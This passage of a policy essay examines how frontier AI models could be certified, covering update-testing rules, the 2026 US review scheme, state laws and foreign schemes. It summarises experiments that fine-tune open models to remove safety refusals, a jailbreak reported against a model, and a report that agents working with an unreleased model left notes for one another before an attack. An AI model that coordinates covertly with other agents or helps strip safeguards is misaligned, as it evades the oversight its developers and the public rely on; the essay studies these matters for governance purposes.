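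Batch tests can miss problems nobody thought to look for. In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, passed the standard tests because the contaminant closely resembled the real drug. American regulators linked the contaminated drug to dozens of deaths. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese factory that supplied the ingredient.

Certifying the process suits AI companies that change their models constantly, which is one of Ball's reasons for regulating the company instead of the model. But inspectors must be able to check the process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to test often enough to keep a "safety buffer" without explaining what the buffer is or how it determines when to test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests that evaluators state in advance which events would require them to reconsider an evaluation. An inspector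 could use a company's records to check whether it had followed a rule such as "rerun the biology tests after any further training".

Process certification also has a weaker basis in AI than in drug manufacturing, because a chemist can check the active ingredient in a new batch of pills, but a retrained model has no equivalent to check. Each version therefore needs some tests, even if the company is well run.

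### A rule for updates every two weeks

Suppose a developer ships an update every two weeks and the full test battery takes 30 days. Testing a year's 26 updates would take 780 days, so one team working every day would fall further behind with each update.

Hiring three teams would clear the queue, but each test would still take 30 days. If the developer releases each version immediately, it will replace the first version on day 14 and the second on day 28, before the first result arrives on day 30. Every version would be uncertified for its entire time on sale. If the developer instead waits for each certificate, its customers will always use a model at least a month old, and urgent repairs will take a month to reach them.

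A tiered rule would keep full tests for the changes most likely to matter:

| Test | Triggers |
|---|---|
| None | Changes that can't affect the model's input or output, such as new billing software |
| Short, 3 days | Reworded instructions, an updated filter, further training for a stated purpose, or a new tool of a kind already tested |
| Full, 30 days | A new base model, a new kind of tool, the first use of memory, removal of a filter, publication of the weights, a clear rise in dangerous abilities, a failed short test, or six months since the last full test |

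If 8 of the year's 26 updates need no test, 16 need a short one and 2 need a full one, testing takes 108 days instead of 780. One team could then serve three such developers. While a full test runs, the developer can keep selling the previous version.

Developers could release urgent security repairs immediately and run a short test within a week, as long as the repairs add no new abilities. The certifier should check how often a developer uses this exception, because one in a hurry may call every update urgent.

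Each short test should compare the new version with the last one that passed a full test, not with the previous update. Otherwise small losses could add up unnoticed, as they can when each certified model becomes the reference for the next.

### What a short test could miss

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of new ones. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. If the outcome type changes for 20 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 2 percent, and experts can read those 20. Some changes will be random, so testers should also run the old version twice on the same requests to see how often its outcomes differ.

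*RADE* points out that this measure does not detect changes in an answer's content. If both versions of the model answer a question about a drug dose and only the new one gets the dose wrong, the measured drift is zero.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an update raised the rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the new version would still have a 37 percent chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 such requests.

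A short test made up only of dangerous requests could miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw little effect on a standard set of harmful requests, because their model's main fault was giving harmful answers to harmless questions. The test should therefore include ordinary questions and questions that resemble the new training data. The certifier can write the second kind only if the developer discloses that data. Three days is also too short to observe a fault that appears after weeks of accumulated memory.

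### Checks after the certificate

Surveillance has to catch what these tests miss. The law could require developers to report serious incidents within days, much faster than safety problems with medicines usually come to light. It should punish developers more harshly for incidents they hide than for those they report. Otherwise, developers will have a reason to conceal incidents.

The certifier can also repeat tests on the live service without warning. If an unannounced change raised the rate of harmful answers to 1 percent, a monthly test with 300 fresh dangerous requests would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful answer in the first month. If the rate were 0.1 percent, finding one would take about four months on average.

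An expiry date is useful even for a model that never changes, because attackers keep finding and sharing new tricks. Cryptographic certificates have typically lasted five years, which is far too long for a frontier model. Six months would fit the rule above. Each certificate should run from its own test date, because with a common deadline, like the one in September, everybody goes to the same testers at once.

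If a serious problem appears, the certifier can suspend the certificate while it investigates, and withdraw it if the developer can't fix the fault. Suspension has to be quick, but losing an AI system overnight would put a hospital's patients in some danger. The developer should therefore keep an earlier certified version ready for use if it doesn't have the same fault. For a minor fault, the certifier could let existing customers continue and record the risk, as FedRAMP does with lapsed modules, but that would be reckless for a model that helps people make weapons.

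### When the weights are public

Suspending or withdrawing a certificate works when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anybody can copy them. The certifier can still withdraw the certificate, and the government can order websites to remove the file and forbid companies to sell services based on it. But anyone who already has a copy can keep using it, without any filter or repair the developer adds later.

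Users can also remove the model's own safeguards. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith cheaply fine-tuned several downloadable models, which went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1 percent. In another experiment, 100 malicious examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards while preserving its other abilities. A high refusal rate is therefore almost no evidence of what a determined person could get from a published model. Before publication, testers have to remove the safeguards themselves, train the model on the dangerous subject and measure what it can then do.

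One advantage of published weights for certification is that any change to the file can be detected. A hospital can check a digital fingerprint to confirm that it has the certified version, and outsiders can repeat the tests for years. This may make the certificate easier to trust when the model is far too weak to help with a serious attack. If the model is close to the limit, though, the certifier should demand a wider margin of safety than it would for a hosted one, because it can approve a doubtful hosted model for three months and then reconsider, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

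## Judging the United States scheme of 2026

No US federal law requires a frontier model to pass a test before release. But in June 2026, the government made Anthropic switch off two models that were already on sale and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Officials then wrote a procedure for reviewing new models but had not published it by mid-October.

### From voluntary tests to a sudden recall

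CAISI, the government's AI testing office, works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what somebody could do after getting past the safeguards. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

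In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409 to that announcement. President Donald Trump signed the order on June 2, and the White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

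A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The early access is meant for defense. If a model can find hundreds of unknown flaws in common software, a software maker or hospital with a few weeks' head start can repair its systems before criminals get the same model.

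Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had launched only days earlier. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer. *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by the pro-democracy group Protect Democracy, states that the company had 90 minutes and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

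The government soon let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models.

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on July 8.

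### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the review procedure required by the June order at the start of August and went through it with selected companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the procedure, citing people briefed on the meetings. The procedure covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's staff have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they want models as close to release as possible.

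Even the companies involved had trouble learning the rules. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they had seen a draft and sent back changes, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version. They therefore relied largely on memory.

Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 for the scheme's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis. One agency soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Officials had blacked out almost everything of substance in those pages.

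On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The review framework was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

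### Whether this is licensing

On paper, a developer doesn't need a licence and could launch a model without the review. Section 3(c) bars using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Center for American Progress argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only, because the June directive showed every developer what the government could do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime". A person familiar with the discussions, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

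The GPT-5.6 episode fits this description well. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to wait, and OpenAI launched broadly once officials agreed. The Fable episode is weaker evidence that the government punishes companies that don't cooperate, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and lost the model anyway. For a developer, this is arguably worse than ordinary licensing, where a company that passes review can normally expect to keep selling its product.

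Neither episode shows what would happen to a company that refused a review altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that one president can use such a power in secret, without rules or a court to check it.

### Which harms the reviewers look for

The order is clearer than many AI policies about which harm it addresses. The classified tests measure hacking ability, and the trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Hacking is a reasonable place to start because testers can check whether a model broke into a practice network, but they can't safely check whether its instructions for making a biological virus would work.

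But under the order, the government does not use tests for biological weapons or loss of control to decide which models to review. CAISI may well test for some of these risks under its own agreements. The August framework reportedly refers to national security risks more generally, which could include almost any serious danger.

The timing also leaves out dangers that appear before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review just before launch would probably miss this, as would the tests of finished models that Apollo Research criticised. The limits on staff access during the review do address the use of models inside the company, but only for up to 30 days.

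The framework also excludes open models. This is an odd exemption from a review before release, because an open model, unlike Fable 5, can't be recalled afterwards. Exempting American developers isn't justified by the usual defence, which is that the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would ignore a voluntary American review. Officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

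The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three other ways the review could miss a danger: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Brianna Rosen, a researcher at IAPS, was more positive, describing the classified tests and the process for identifying covered models as important steps towards a more systematic approach.

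### A threshold for review but none for release

The order's threshold determines which models the government examines, but not which ones may go on sale. Suppose the NSA reviews any model that can break into at least 30 of 100 practice networks, and a new model breaks into 45. The government would then ask for access, but the order contains no rule for what happens next. Officials might clear this model but object to one that breaks into 60, or they might consider only the model's safeguards.

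The threshold is secret. When Axios asked how companies know which models are covered, one source summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that this secrecy lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling anybody.

There are good reasons to classify the tests. A foreign government might use a published list of practice networks to find out which American systems are weak, and developers could train their models on the list. But those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the appeal procedure or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking and leaves the rest of the framework unclassified. A White House official seemed to agree that the framework was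 unclassified but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Secrecy also affects competition. A company that attended the August meeting can plan its launch around the review, while one that wasn't invited has to guess. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right want the text published, and that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan reports that some of these developers worry customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though nobody has said what the approval means.

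### The criterion implied by the Fable 5 recall

The June directive is the best public evidence of what the government may count as a failure. The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known.

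Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt.

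Suppose 1,000 skilled people try to get past a model's safeguards in its first week, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a narrow jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). If a rule allowed no narrow jailbreaks, whether a model met it would therefore depend mostly on how many people had tried to find one, and popular models would fail first.

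Anthropic also argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A grounding-model scheme would make the same comparison, with GPT-5.5 as the reference. The argument has some merit, but a few easy flaws can't show that two models are equally dangerous, and Mythos had alarmed officials because it could find hard ones. Testers could have tried both models on the same 200 flaws of varying difficulty, using the jailbreak on Fable. If Fable found 40 and GPT-5.5 found 38, the jailbreak would add little danger. If Fable found 120 instead, a quick recall would be much easier to defend.

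The public has only one side's account of the evidence, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting its model back. The government may have had information it couldn't share, even with the company.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the supposed fault, because they restrict foreigners and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without a worldwide shutdown, but would not fix a jailbreak.

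### Who writes the tests and who decides

The NSA is a sensible choice to write hacking tests, because few organisations know more about breaking into computers. It also knows of unpublished software flaws, so it can write test questions that no model has seen in training. Developers can't avoid assessment by staying out of the framework, because the order directs the NSA to test their models either way (Breaking Defense, 2026).

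The NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do classified work and take no money from AI developers. That would add time to a 30-day review, but the centres already have the secure buildings and staff.

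The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses, which would make it a second-party assessor rather than an independent one. A separate presidential memorandum from June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Because the NSA hacks foreign networks, it has an obvious reason to want a powerful hacking tool a month before anyone else. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced a decision.

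The power to stop a model lies elsewhere. The Commerce Department issued the June directive, the NSA runs the classified tests, CAISI has its own agreements with developers, and a mixed group of officials carries out the August framework. Outsiders cannot know whose view would prevail if the NSA found a model harmless and a Commerce official disagreed. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, wants a civilian agency in charge because it "can be seen and questioned".

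If a trusted partner such as a bank gets a new model weeks before its rivals, it can use the model to make money as well as to protect its customers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no criteria for who qualifies, so nobody can judge whether the government chose well. It wants NIST, the standards agency, to publish criteria.

### How a developer can object

Anthropic had no practical way to contest the June directive before it took effect. It had 90 minutes, a letter without specifics and some evidence given verbally. It complied, published its objections and negotiated.

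The June order doesn't give developers a right to appeal either. Like most executive orders, it ends with a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's classification could refuse to take part, but few companies would risk that after what happened to Anthropic.

A lawsuit against the directive would probably have been hard to win. The main export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. If the directive relied on that statute, Anthropic would have had to argue that the government had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A company called Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23, but the controls ended a week later.

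Suspending a model before hearing objections can be justified. If a jailbreak really let any user attack hospitals, the model should not stay on sale during a month of legal argument. A fair emergency procedure would still require the government to give its reasons in writing within a few days, show the evidence to a few employees with security clearance, and let an independent reviewer end the suspension. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

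### What clearance attests

The "green light" for GPT-5.6 was not a certificate. It identified a model and came on a known date, but it was not tied to any published criterion. Customers could conclude from it that officials had dropped their request for a limited release, but not that the model had passed a test.

The return of Fable 5 is equally hard to interpret because no criterion was stated. The controls could have ended because Anthropic had fixed a fault, officials had changed their minds about the evidence, or the two sides had compromised. Each explanation would have different implications for a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

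The review may still make cleared models safer on average, but only if it catches most of the dangerous ones. If 5 percent of submitted models are dangerous, and the review catches a tenth of them and objects to no safe ones, about 4.5 percent of the cleared models are still dangerous. The government could help outsiders judge this, without revealing any test questions, by publishing how many models it has reviewed, how many it objected to, and how often its testers found faults planted in a model.

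The August framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before their release. The government might hear about such incidents privately, but the public can't check whether the reviews catch the right dangers.

### What the state laws require instead

California, New York and Illinois have taken almost the opposite approach. Their laws are public and apply to the largest developers whether or not they volunteer, but no state agency tests models, and none of the laws sets a minimum score for models.

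California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

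New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the closest any of the three states came to a pass mark, although somebody would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

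Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

The states differ most on how fast a company must report an incident. California allows 15 days after the company discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will probably follow the shorter deadline.

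Axios reports that these state laws don't cover the July attack at Hugging Face. Most of the events that California defines as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies send their reports to a state office, which publishes only anonymous summaries, so a customer can't look up a particular model's record.

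### What compliance with the state laws shows

Because each company writes its own framework, two companies can both comply while accepting very different risks. Suppose one promises to delay any model that gives an amateur useful help with a known virus, and another promises to delay a model only if it could design a new virus by itself. If both released a model that helps amateurs but can't design viruses, only the first company would break its promise, and it could be fined even though its standard was safer. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

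Compliance does show that the company has written down its standard and can be punished for ignoring it. Critics can compare the frameworks and argue that one is too weak, which they can't do with the federal one. An employee who sees the company break its standard has something specific to report.

The fines give large companies little reason to worry. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 11 minutes. Publicity, or the risk that a court will use the violation as evidence of negligence, may matter more.

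The Illinois audits could add independent evidence that companies follow their frameworks. But since the law sets no pass mark, auditors will mostly be checking whether a company followed the law's procedures and kept its own promises. A company could get a clean audit by reliably following a weak framework that requires very little. A buyer who reads that a developer "complies with all state AI safety laws" should therefore read the developer's framework, find the threshold for the harm that matters to them, and check whether anybody outside the company has tested the model against that threshold.

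## Judging AI certificates issued or planned in other countries

Several schemes outside the United States offer a document or mark that a vendor might call an AI certificate, but the checks behind them differ widely.

| Scheme | What somebody examines | Pass criterion | Who examines it | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | One system and its intended use | Legal requirements, mostly without numbers | Usually the provider | A signed declaration and the CE marking |
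| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The standard's requirements | A private auditor | A certificate for the organisation |
| AI Verify, Singapore | One system and the company's procedures | None | Usually the company | A report |
| Malta's state scheme | One system and its documents | The authority's rules and the applicant's own description | An auditor the authority has approved | A state certificate |
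| UAE national laboratory | Models, agents and applications | National policies and global standards, with no known thresholds | A state laboratory with vendors' tools | A national mark |

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI by its use. It lists high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, scoring borrowers and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It also covers AI in products that already need an outside check, including many medical devices.

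Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. This covers risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE marking. In ISO's terms this is a first-party assessment, so a vendor that calls such a product "EU-certified" is misleading its customers.

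Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to do these checks. Providers of systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features must use one unless they have fully applied official European standards. AI in a medical device goes through the usual procedure for devices, which requires a notified body for all but the lowest-risk products. (TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that missed the PIP implant fraud.)

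The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. Suppose one company's hiring software ranks applicants as experts would in 90 percent of cases and a rival's does so in 75 percent. Both products could carry the CE marking if each company can defend its figure as appropriate, so a buyer learns more about accuracy from the instructions than from the marking.

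Technical standards are meant to make these requirements more precise, and a provider that follows an official one is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and then aimed to have the main ones ready around the end of 2026. The presumption applies only after the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, which takes more time.

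Largely because of this delay, EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Nobody needs an AI Act certificate yet, so probably few or none exist. A vendor that advertises "AI Act compliance" for a high-risk system in 2026 is describing its own preparations.

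### EU duties for general-purpose models

Developers of frontier models have had separate duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice, which includes the "safe reference model" rule, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

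None of this produces a certificate. A developer can truthfully say that it has signed the code, but not that the EU has approved its model, because the EU has no approval step before release. The Commission can run its own tests, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with New York's $1 million.

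### A certificate for the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, an organisation has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, and review its own performance. The standard also lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from. An organisation can leave out some of these if it justifies doing so.

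A private auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit every year. ISO does not issue the certificates. Many other bodies do, so a full count is hard to find, but hundreds of organisations probably hold one.

TradeArabia's *DIFC first to get ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* reports that in November 2026 the Dubai International Financial Centre became the first financial centre in the world to get this certificate. Since an organisation that is not an AI model can hold the certificate, holding it does not establish a model's refusal rate. Anthropic also holds the certificate, and first got it in January 2025, before it had built Fable or Mythos.

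The organisation sets its own limits on acceptable risk. In principle, a company could record that its chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in 2 percent of answers, have a manager accept that risk and still pass the audit. A certificate holder may claim that its management system meets the standard, but the rules for auditors forbid the holder to put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product passed.

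The certificate is still useful, because a company that keeps good records and has a named person in charge of incidents is more likely to notice a fault. It is evidence about what Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, which no test of the finished model could reveal.

### Singapore's report without a pass mark

Singapore's government released AI Verify in 2022 and made it free, open-source software the next year. More than 50 companies tried the pilot version. A company uses the software on its own computers to run technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness. It also fills in a questionnaire, giving evidence of its procedures. The software then produces a report.

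Suppose a bank uses Singapore's toolkit to test a model that approves 70 percent of men's loan applications and 60 percent of women's. The report would include the ten-point gap, but the bank and its customers would have to decide whether the gap is acceptable. Singapore states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias.

There are therefore no AI Verify certificates, and a company may claim only that it has run the tests. The company chooses the test data, can run the tests again after a bad result, and doesn't have to publish anything. But a buyer who gets the full report can apply their own threshold, which they can't do with a certificate alone.

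The first technical tests suited models that sort or predict, such as the loan model. Singapore added a toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One of the main lessons was that testers have to work out which failures matter for each application, because they can't tell this from general benchmarks.

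### Malta's early state certificate

Malta tried state certification years before most governments considered it. In 2018 it created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority to certify blockchain software, and soon extended the scheme to AI. Malta's 2019 AI strategy promoted this as the world's first national AI certification programme.

The scheme was voluntary. The applicant described what its system did and how. An independent auditor approved by the authority then checked whether the system matched that description and the authority's rules. The applicant also needed a technical administrator who could step in if something went wrong, and a secure log of what the system had done. For AI, the guidelines added a "harness", a layer of ordinary software that keeps the AI's output within set limits.

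Much of this design was sensible. The harness is similar to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which is to surround an AI with simpler systems that engineers can check. But a system could match a modest description and still be of little use. A harness is also much easier to build for a program that outputs a price than for one that outputs free text.

Very few companies seem to have obtained a certificate, probably because an audit cost money and a company could sell the same software in Malta without one. Foreign customers had never heard of the certificate, so they had no reason to ask for it. The authority later added a cheaper sandbox for start-ups and now helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Malta's experience suggests that a careful voluntary scheme can fail just because no buyer, insurer or regulator asks for the certificate.

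### The UAE's national laboratory

The United Arab Emirates announced its National AI Test and Validation Lab in May 2026. The government's Cyber Security Council runs it with the American networking company Cisco and the AI company Open Innovation AI. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*, the laboratory will serve government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and private companies, and systems that pass will get a national certification mark.

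The published criteria give little detail. Open Innovation AI (2026) refers to the UAE's cybersecurity policies and to global standards. crypto.news' *UAE launches national AI testing lab to certify models and agents* lists three kinds of weakness the laboratory looks for: prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), data leakage, and risks from agents that act on their own. No pass threshold appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a certified agent resisted every attack or only 80 percent of them. The number of marks awarded doesn't appear to be public either.

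These are mostly security tests. An agent that never leaks a patient's record could pass them and still give the patient bad advice.

The scale also limits how closely anyone can examine each agent. HiDubai Focus' *UAE Launches National AI Test and Validation Lab* reports that the laboratory is already operating and expects to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. If it handled 30,000 and an expert spent one day on each, it would need about 136 experts working 220 days a year. Software will therefore have to do most of the analysis, and the founders plan to automate the attacks with two commercial products, Cisco AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's own security software.

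Cisco also sells AI Defense to companies to protect their AI systems. A company could use Cisco's product to filter attacks and then take a test that uses Cisco's product to generate them. If the filter and the test are based on the same list of known attacks, both will miss the same new ones, and the result will make the system look safer than it is. Customers might also reasonably guess that buying Cisco's product improves their chances of passing. There is no evidence that the laboratory favours anyone, and a government that wants to start quickly has to get its tools from somewhere. The government could reduce the problem by also using a rival's tools and by publishing pass rates for systems with and without the vendors' products.

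### Britain's argument over compulsory tests

Britain issues no AI certificate and has no general law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models only with developers' permission. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in this arrangement. The first is that nobody has defined which harms to prevent or how much risk to accept. The list also includes that AISI has no legal right to see a model, that developers need not produce safety evidence before release, and that no one can halt a release.

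The committee wants the government to fill these gaps and ministers who answer to Parliament to decide which risks society should accept. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as published weights.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, made a similar case on December 5. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wants an established requirement, like the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, for developers to give independent researchers access to models before release. She also compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of £1 to every £25,000.

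Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing the next day. His main reason, Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, was that developers might respond to a British law by withholding their best models, leaving Britain without the tools it needs to defend itself against attackers who have them. Reynolds also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, since the AI race is largely between the United States and China. Officials reportedly fear that if a new regulator is created, AISI could lose the early access that developers now give it voluntarily.

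Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In its report, the committee accepts part of Reynolds's premise, noting that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

Britain does risk losing access to models. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a new model that handled images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell their models there despite the AI Act. Britain is a much smaller market, so a developer would tolerate less regulation there. Having to hand over the safety evidence it already prepares for the EU or California would add little work. A separate British test with a three-month wait, however, might well make it launch elsewhere first.

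Reynolds's argument is strongest for the worst harms. If a model helps someone abroad make a virus, Britain gains very little by keeping that model off its own market. The argument is much weaker for harms to the people who use the product, such as a British patient who gets bad advice, because a condition of sale protects them directly.

The government had already resisted a law at the Labour Party conference in September, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to build a frontier language model in Britain and refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also doesn't apply to models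 that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

The government would rather negotiate common rules during its G20 presidency in 2027, under a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would include independent verification. If many countries required the same test, a developer could hardly avoid all of those countries, which would answer Reynolds's main objection. But the negotiations could take years, and until they succeed, AISI depends on companies that can withdraw their cooperation at any time.

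### A hospital reads a certificate

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a chatbot that answers discharged patients' questions about their medicines, and the brochure describes the chatbot as "certified to ISO/IEC 42001". The hospital may infer that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI risks at the vendor, but it still has a lot to check.

| Question | What the hospital may infer | What it must still check |
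|---|---|---|
| Is the certificate valid? | Nothing from the brochure alone | The issuer's register, the expiry date and whether a recognised body accredits the issuer |
| Does it cover this chatbot? | Only that it covers the activities in its stated scope | Whether the scope includes the team that builds the chatbot |
| Is the underlying model safe? | Very little if another company built it | Which model and version it uses, and who tested them |
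| Are the answers correct? | Nothing | A sample of real questions, marked by pharmacists |
| Could it leak patients' records? | The vendor has a procedure for such risks | An attack on the chatbot as connected to the hospital's systems |
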